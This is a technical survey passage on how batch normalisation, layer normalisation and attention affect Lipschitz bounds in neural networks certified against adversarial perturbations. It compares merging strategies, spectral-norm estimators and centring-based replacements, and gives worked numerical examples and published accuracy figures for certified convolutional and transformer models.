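At inference, batch normalisation and the convolution before it can be treated as one linear layer. Let W be the convolution's matrix and b its bias, and let D be the diagonal matrix of the multipliers |γᵢ|/√(σᵢ² + ε), with the signs of the γᵢ restored. The two layers together compute

DWx + D(b − μ) + β.

Only the combined matrix DW affects the Lipschitz constant. Tsuzuku and colleagues bound it directly, which never gives a larger value than multiplying separate bounds for D and W. Suppose the convolution leaves one channel unchanged and shrinks another to a tenth, and batch normalisation then multiplies the second channel by 10. The separate constants are 1 and 10, so their product is 10, but the two layers together leave every input unchanged and have a constant of 1. If an activation comes between the convolution and the normalisation, the normalisation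 can instead merge with the next convolution.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also use the inference-time formula for the layer's Lipschitz constant during training, even though the layer then divides by batch statistics. In their experiments, this was enough to keep the constant small. The certificate is still valid because it applies only to the trained network.

Merging tightens the bound but does not limit the constant. To limit it, *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) penalised the convolutions while training an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, and the constant of each convolution together with its batch normalisation fell. *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers* instead limits the singular values of the merged layer, which stops the normalisation from compensating for a smaller convolution.

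### Estimates that approach from below

Certifying a merged layer still requires a reliable estimate of its largest singular value. Power iteration approaches this value from below, so it can inflate the certified radius. Brau and colleagues recommend bounding the value from above instead, for example by Gram iteration.

Gram iteration uses the fact that the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries is never less than its largest singular value. Replacing a matrix M by MᵀM squares all its singular values, so after a few replacements the largest one dominates the sum. Taking the root that undoes the repeated squaring gives an upper bound on the largest singular value of M.

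The table compares the two methods on a matrix that stretches one direction by 10 and a perpendicular direction by 9. Power iteration starts from a vector whose component in the second direction is three times its component in the first.

| Step | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.10 | 11.34 |
| 2 | 9.15 | 10.46 |
| 3 | 9.21 | 10.11 |
| True value | 10 | 10 |

Stopping power iteration at the third step makes the radius about 9% too large. With ten such layers, the radius would be more than twice as large as it should be. Stopping Gram iteration early only makes the radius smaller than necessary.

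Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term to power iteration, but this still leaves a small chance of an underestimate. With one random starting vector, their theorem guarantees the corrected value with a probability of only about 20%, so they need many starting vectors.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, removed this uncertainty with a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about its programs. The certifier computes upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants once, using exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and reuses them for every prediction. Its proof covers fully connected ReLU networks without biases. Merging batch normalisation into a layer adds a bias, so the proof would have to be extended, although a bias doesn't change the layer's Lipschitz constant.

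Tobler and colleagues also traced the false MNIST certificates mentioned in the first section to a programming error, not to power iteration. They repeatedly halved the weights of a network's second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer, which left the predictions essentially unchanged. The older certifier mishandled the tiny weights and computed a constant that was far too small. Attacks then succeeded within the certified radius on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Batch normalisation can create a similar imbalance, with small weights followed by a large multiplier, which is another reason to merge the layers before computing constants.

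### Limiting the scale or removing it

Dividing the layer's output by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz, but this can prevent the network from learning. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) reports that networks with this change tended to diverge or failed to train. A likely reason is that every channel is divided by the largest channel's multiplier. For example, multipliers of 1 and 10 become 0.1 and 1, and the first channel almost disappears after a few layers.

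The paper's solution gives each layer one scaling factor, shared by all its channels, with an upper limit c. If c = 2, the multipliers in the example become 0.2 and 2. The layer's constant is then at most c, and c can differ from layer to layer. *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity* uses a simpler version that sets the same limit for every batch normalisation layer and enforces it by constraining γ. Both versions give a finite bound, but the limits multiply across layers, so twenty layers with c = 1.5 have a combined bound of about 3,300.

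Batch centring avoids this growth by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. At inference, it shifts every input by the same amount, so it preserves all distances and gradients, and its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1. Boissin and colleagues include it in Orthogonium as a replacement for batch normalisation. The shift can change the norms of the feature maps, although they say that batch centring preserves them.

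Centring cannot correct large differences in spread between channels. This matters less in a network with orthogonal convolutions, which preserve the overall size of the signal without normalisation. At inference, centring is equivalent to changing a bias, so any benefit comes from making training easier. The ℓ∞-distance networks described earlier also centre their outputs without rescaling them.

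Many certified networks leave out normalisation. *Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) argues that such networks had stayed shallow mainly because they lacked batch normalisation, residual connections and careful initialisation. Later results suggest that batch normalisation is not essential for depth. LipNeXt trains with 128 blocks, none of which contain batch normalisation, though the extra depth helped only slightly.

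The drop in ordinary accuracy is harder to measure, because certified networks usually also differ from standard ones in their convolutions, activations and loss functions. The failed training runs with strictly 1-Lipschitz batch normalisation show that its scaling can matter, but not how much accuracy a network loses when other layers keep the signal at a stable size.

### Batch normalisation in certified training

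Networks certified by bound propagation can keep batch normalisation. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) describes how interval bound propagation handles a linear layer with matrix W. It multiplies the centres of the intervals between the lower and upper bounds by W, and their widths by |W|, the matrix of absolute values. Batch normalisation at inference is a linear layer with a diagonal matrix, so it multiplies each interval's width by the absolute value of its channel's multiplier.

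Merging batch normalisation with the previous convolution does not tighten these intervals. Because D is diagonal, |DW| equals |D||W|, so the interval widths are the same either way. Merging helped in the earlier ℓ2 example because it replaced the product of the two layers' worst cases with the worst case of the combined layer, but interval propagation already tracks each channel separately.

During training, the network also needs a mean and variance to normalise the intervals. The standard method, which *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (2021) follows, computes them from the unperturbed images and uses the same values for the lower and upper bounds. It therefore ignores how a perturbation would change the batch statistics. This does not weaken the final certificate, because the statistics are fixed at inference.

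If a channel's standard deviation is below 1, normalising it with γ = 1 usually widens its intervals. The paper's weight initialisation is meant to keep intervals narrow, but it also makes the standard deviations small, so normalisation partly undoes the narrowing. In a seven-layer network on CIFAR-10, the initialisation still produced narrower intervals during the first five epochs.

Batch normalisation can widen an interval without increasing the uncertainty relative to the ordinary variation between images. Suppose a channel has a standard deviation of 0.1 and an interval of width 0.2. After normalisation, the standard deviation is about 1 and the width about 2, so the interval still spans two standard deviations.

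## Layer normalisation and its replacements

Layer normalisation rescales each input by that input's own mean and spread. For a vector x with d entries, it computes

LN(x)ᵢ = γᵢ (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + βᵢ,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the d entries, γ and β are a learned scale and offset, and ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁵. Transformers rely on this layer. They split the input into tokens (pieces of text or patches of an image), represent each token as a vector, and normalise each vector separately. With γ = 1, the layer's Lipschitz constant is 1/√ε, or about 316, and without ε it has no finite constant.

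RMS normalisation is a version of layer normalisation that takes slightly less computation. It leaves out the mean and the offset, so it only divides x by √(‖x‖²/d + ε) and multiplies by γ (*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization*, 2025). With γ = 1 and β = 0, neither layer can produce an output with norm greater than √d. Both can still map two almost identical inputs to distant outputs, because bounding the output's norm does not limit how fast the output changes with the input.

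### The constant depends on the spread

Let v be the input x with its mean subtracted, and let s = √(σ² + ε), where σ² = ‖v‖²/d is the variance of the entries. With γ = 1 and β = 0, layer normalisation outputs v/s. Batch normalisation in training mode applies the same formula to one channel's values across a batch, so its slopes are the same. Adding the same amount to every entry leaves the output unchanged. For the rest of a small change, the layer multiplies the part perpendicular to v by 1/s and the part parallel to v by ε/s³, which is never larger than 1/s. The norm of the Jacobian is therefore at most 1/s, a bound that *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) also proves. This bound rises as the variance falls and reaches 1/√ε when all entries are equal. The Jacobian norm of RMS normalisation reaches the same value at the zero vector. With a learned scale,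 *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) gives the bound max |γᵢ|/√ε.

Layer normalisation can be steep even when its input has a large norm. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives the example (100, 100, 100), where the layer is at its steepest because the entries have no spread.

Layer normalisation can greatly magnify the distance between two nearly constant vectors. For example, the inputs (5, 5, 5.001, 5.001) and (5.001, 5.001, 5, 5) are 0.002 apart. With ε = 10⁻⁵, the first becomes about (−0.156, −0.156, 0.156, 0.156) and the second becomes its negative, so the outputs are 0.625 apart, or 312 times as far. Without ε, the outputs are (−1, −1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and the factor is 2,000. If the entries differ by 0.00001 instead of 0.001, the factor without ε rises to 200,000.

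Adding one such layer to a 1-Lipschitz network reduces the certified radius for a margin of 1 from 0.707 to 0.002. A 12-block transformer with two such layers per block has 24, and the product of their Lipschitz constants is 10⁶⁰.

### Why published constants differ

*Understanding Optimization of Deep Learning via Jacobian Matrix and Lipschitz Constant* (2023) gives a constant of √d · max |γᵢ|/√ε, which for d = 768 is about 28 times the value above. Both constants are correct, but they apply to different formulas. The larger one is for a layer that adds ε to the squared length ‖v‖² instead of the variance ‖v‖²/d, which is equivalent to dividing ε by d. A designer therefore has to check where the code adds ε to know which constant applies.

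Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that ε makes layer normalisation Lipschitz in ℓ∞, with a bound they call loose. Ye, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization*, give the bound d · max |γᵢ|/√ε. The ℓ2 constant implies the tighter bound √d · max |γᵢ|/√ε, because a vector's ℓ2 norm is at least its ℓ∞ norm and at most √d times it.

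For RMS normalisation, *Terminal Velocity Matching* (2025) bounds each entry of the Jacobian by √(2/ε). This proves that the Lipschitz constant is finite, but adding up the squares of all d² entries gives a bound about 1,100 times too high at d = 768.

### The division that cannot be merged

Batch normalisation can be merged into a neighbouring weight matrix at inference because its statistics are saved numbers. Layer normalisation computes its statistics from the input even at inference, so it is not a linear map. Without ε, it gives (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) the same output, which a matrix followed by a fixed offset can do only if the matrix maps (1, 2, 3) to zero.

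Most of the layer can still be merged into adjacent linear layers. Subtracting the mean is linear, so it can be merged into a linear layer directly before the normalisation, and γ and β can be merged into one directly after it. Only the division by s remains, and this step has the large Lipschitz constant.

If every input to the layer has a standard deviation of at least σ₀, the layer magnifies the distance between any two of them by at most 1/√(σ₀² + ε). For σ₀ = 0.5, this lowers the constant from 316 to 2. The bound holds even if the line between two such inputs passes through a point with no spread. This is because a second layer can be defined that agrees with layer normalisation on the allowed inputs and divides v by the fixed number √(σ₀² + ε) on all others. The second layer is continuous, and its slope never exceeds the bound.

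A certificate also requires proof that no perturbation can push the standard deviation below σ₀. The standard deviation equals ‖v‖/√d, so it falls by at most r/√d when the layer's input moves a distance r. If a token has 768 entries and a standard deviation of 1, and its vector moves by at most 1, the standard deviation stays above 0.96 and the layer's constant is at most 1.04 over that region. Layer normalisation may therefore barely increase the network's Lipschitz bound near a typical input.

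The condition is hard to meet because the distance r is the size of the perturbation when it reaches this layer. It therefore depends on every earlier layer, and loose bounds there quickly make it larger than the spread. The condition must also hold for every token. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* points out that the smallest spread among the tokens is the one that matters, so a single nearly constant token can bring back most of the factor of 316.

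### Centring without dividing

Removing the division leaves centring, which subtracts the mean. Write x as m·1 + v, where m is the mean and 1 is the vector of ones. The entries of v add up to zero, so v is perpendicular to 1, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

‖x‖² = d·m² + ‖v‖².

The output v is therefore never longer than x. Centring is linear, so the same inequality applies to the difference of two inputs, and centring never increases the distance between them. Its matrix, P = I − (1/d)·11ᵀ, has singular value 0 in the direction of 1 and singular value 1 in the d − 1 directions orthogonal to it.

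Batch centring at inference subtracts a saved mean, which preserves all distances. Subtracting the input's own mean removes its component along the all-ones vector, so the operation is 1-Lipschitz but not gradient norm preserving. Only one dimension is lost, which matters little in wide layers, and repeating the operation removes nothing more because a centred vector already has a mean of zero.

*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds a transformer from Lipschitz layers, including a centring layer called CenterNorm. CenterNorm multiplies the centred vector by d/(d − 1) before applying γ and β. This factor raises the diagonal entries of the centring matrix P from (d − 1)/d to 1. The paper describes it as a heuristic against the shrinking of eigenvalues by centring, but centring doesn't shrink the d − 1 directions it keeps, and no factor can restore the one it removes.

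CenterNorm's constant with γ = 1 is therefore d/(d − 1). Qi and colleagues derive the same value but treat it as 1 for simplicity. At d = 768 it is 1.0013, but the error compounds in narrow, deep networks. The smallest version built on CSwin, an existing vision transformer, has 25 blocks with two CenterNorms each, and 50 of these layers at a width of 64 would have a combined constant of 2.2. Leaving out the factor d/(d − 1) would avoid this with no drawback. The learned scale γ also needs a limit, since the constant is proportional to its largest entry.

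### Capping the length

Another replacement divides x by max(1, ‖x‖), which shortens vectors longer than 1 to length 1 and leaves the rest unchanged. This is projection onto the unit ball, so it is 1-Lipschitz, and the LipSim network uses it as its last layer. Dividing by ‖x‖ instead has no finite Lipschitz constant near zero.

Capping a vector's length at 1 removes small changes along the direction of any longer vector and divides small changes perpendicular to it by the vector's length. At a length of 10, a perpendicular change shrinks to a tenth of its size, but the certificate is still computed with a Lipschitz constant of 1 for the layer. A higher cap reduces this loss and keeps the constant at 1.

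Centring a token and then capping its norm at √d gives v / max(1, σ), which is 1-Lipschitz everywhere. This matches layer normalisation without ε when the token's standard deviation is at least 1, and only centres the token otherwise. Setting ε = 1 in ordinary layer normalisation also lowers the constant to 1, but it divides a token with standard deviation 1 by 1.41. None of the transformer experiments described below tests either option.

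### Attention is a second obstacle

Attention, like layer normalisation, has no finite Lipschitz constant, so replacing layer normalisation alone doesn't make a transformer certifiable. An attention layer uses three learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value for each token. It scores every pair of tokens by the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by √d. Softmax turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for that token is the weighted average of all the values.

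Kim and colleagues proved that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. This is because it multiplies tokens by tokens. Suppose each token is a single number, the query, key and value matrices all equal 1, and the tokens are 0, a and −a. Raising the first token slightly shifts its weights towards a and away from −a, and its output rises (2a² + 1)/3 times as fast as the token. That factor is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no constant covers all inputs. Hu and colleagues, in the appendix to their LiResNet paper, attribute the problem to softmax, but *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax has a constant of only 1/2 in every ℓp norm.

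Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if the token norms are bounded. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) cites a result that the constant then grows as √n for n tokens. Layer normalisation bounds the norms, since its d-dimensional outputs have norm at most √d when γ = 1 and β = 0. Removing it from a transformer therefore removes a very large factor from the network's Lipschitz bound, but also removes the guarantee that attention's constant is finite, so a designer has to change both layers together.

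Kim and colleagues proposed scoring tokens by the negative squared distance between query and key. This L2 attention is Lipschitz on all inputs if queries and keys share a weight matrix. According to Luo and colleagues, the bound on its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant grows roughly as √n · log n, where n is the number of tokens. *CertViT* (2023), which adapts L2 attention to pre-trained vision transformers, says that simply forcing the constant down makes the networks hard to train and leaves both ordinary and certified accuracy very low.

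### LipsFormer was built for stable training

Qi and colleagues wanted transformers that train without warmup, a period of very small learning rates at the start. They replaced layer normalisation with CenterNorm, and replaced dot-product attention with a cosine version that divides each query, key and value by its length. They also multiplied each residual branch by a small learned weight α, and scaled each initial weight matrix so that its largest singular value was 1.

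On ImageNet, the smallest version based on CSwin reached 83.5% accuracy, against 82.7% for CSwin itself. In shorter runs of 100 epochs without warmup, the network reached 81.6% with CenterNorm and 80.3% with no normalisation. It did not converge with ordinary layer normalisation, and it diverged with dot-product attention. These runs show that centring can replace layer normalisation in this design, but they are weaker evidence against layer normalisation in general, since standard transformers train with it when they use warmup.

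The paper proves that if α is 1 divided by the number of residual blocks, the Lipschitz constant of the whole network is at most e^κ, where κ is the largest Lipschitz constant of any block's own function. For κ = 1 that would be about 2.7, which is a very good bound. However, cosine attention divides each query q by √(‖q‖² + ε), and does the same for keys and values, so the attention layer reintroduces the factor 1/√ε that CenterNorm removed. With 49 tokens, ε = 10⁻⁵, and every weight norm and scaling factor set to 1, the paper's bound for a single attention layer is about 1.5 million. Using that as κ makes e^κ useless for certification.

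The guarantee also holds only at the start of training, because nothing limits the weights afterwards. Qi and colleagues say that one could constrain them.

### Enforcing a bound throughout training

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) removed all activation normalisation and instead limited the weights after each training step. They note that LipsFormer's official code may set ε to zero in its attention layers, which would leave LipsFormer without a Lipschitz bound.

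Their transformer keeps dot-product attention but divides the scores by d instead of √d. Each residual connection takes a weighted average of its input and the block's output, so it is 1-Lipschitz if the block is. To bound the network's constant, a program uses the weight norms to calculate how large any token can become at each layer and then uses those limits to bound attention. Muon, the optimiser, produces updates with a known largest singular value, which makes it easier to keep the weights within their limit.

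A small model trained on Shakespeare's text, with a Lipschitz bound below 2, predicted 60% of characters correctly. The models in the table have 145 million parameters and were trained on internet text. Accuracy is the share of next tokens predicted correctly, and the weight limit applies to a rescaled version of the largest singular value.

| Model | Weight limit | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy (%) |
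|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4 |
| LipsFormer | none | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7 billion | 30.1 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5 |
| Newhouse and colleagues | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5 |

In these results, a transformer trained without layer normalisation when its weights were limited, but diverged when they were not. However, the network that matched the standard one needed four times as much training text, and its Lipschitz bound is far too large to certify anything. With a weight limit of 1, no token can exceed a root-mean-square size of 1, so attention's Lipschitz constant stays bounded. With a higher limit, tokens can grow from layer to layer, attention's constant grows with them, and the layers' constants multiply together.

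The true sensitivity is probably much lower than 10²⁶⁴. On one batch, the largest activation in that network was 160, compared with 148,480 in the standard transformer, so the network operates far from the worst case that the bound assumes. The bounds also use the largest root-mean-square size of any token as their norm, rather than ℓ2. Converting them to ℓ2 for the output of a whole sequence can multiply them by √n, which would turn the bound of 10 into 320 for 1,024 tokens.

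### Certified accuracy without layer normalisation

In 2023, Hu and colleagues called layer normalisation "nonviable" for Lipschitz certification and compared image-classification transformers without it. They replaced standard attention with either OLSA, an attention layer designed to be Lipschitz, or a spatial MLP, which mixes tokens using learned weights that are the same for every input. In some networks they also replaced the feed-forward part with a linear residual layer, x + Wx, whose Lipschitz constant can be bounded directly from the matrix I + W. The table gives certified robust accuracy at 36/255, in percent.

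| Token mixing | Feed-forward part | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLSA | standard | 56.6 | 28.4 |
| Spatial MLP | standard | 62.6 | 33.7 |
| Spatial MLP | linear residual | 63.3 | 36.5 |
| LiResNet (convolutional) | – | 66.9 | 38.3 |

Replacing OLSA's input-dependent attention with a spatial MLP added 6.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.3 on CIFAR-100. None of these networks has layer normalisation, so this gap reflects the effect of attention and its loose bound.

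Later designs also replaced attention. *LipShiFT* (2025) presents a certified "vision transformer" that shifts channels between neighbouring positions instead, because the bound for L2 attention depends on the input size. LipNeXt, which also has no normalisation layers, uses shifts too. Hu and colleagues say they chose shifts because attention's Lipschitz constant is not straightforward to control.

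Brau and colleagues write in their tutorial that they know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models, and they consider Lipschitz transformers better suited to stable training than to certification. The OLSA network is a partial exception. It is certified at the standard radius for convolutional networks, but scores 10 points below LiResNet on both datasets.

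Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, construct an attention layer that is 1-Lipschitz in the query token x when the context, the set of tokens x attends to, is fixed. The layer subtracts a multiple η of the attention average from x. This average is the gradient of a convex function of x, and its slope in any direction lies between 0 and B², where B is the length of the longest value vector. If η is at most 2/B², the layer's slope lies between −1 and 1. For the context 0, 10, −10 in the earlier example, B² is 100, so η can be at most 0.02. At the query 0, the average has a slope of 66.7, and the layer's slope is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7, or about −0.33.

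Furuya and colleagues prove that networks of such layers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in the query and has a finite Lipschitz constant in the context, as long as the tokens stay in a bounded region. The result holds regardless of the number of tokens. An attacker who alters an image can change every token at once, so a certificate would also need the constant for changes to the context, which Furuya and colleagues prove is finite but do not limit to 1.
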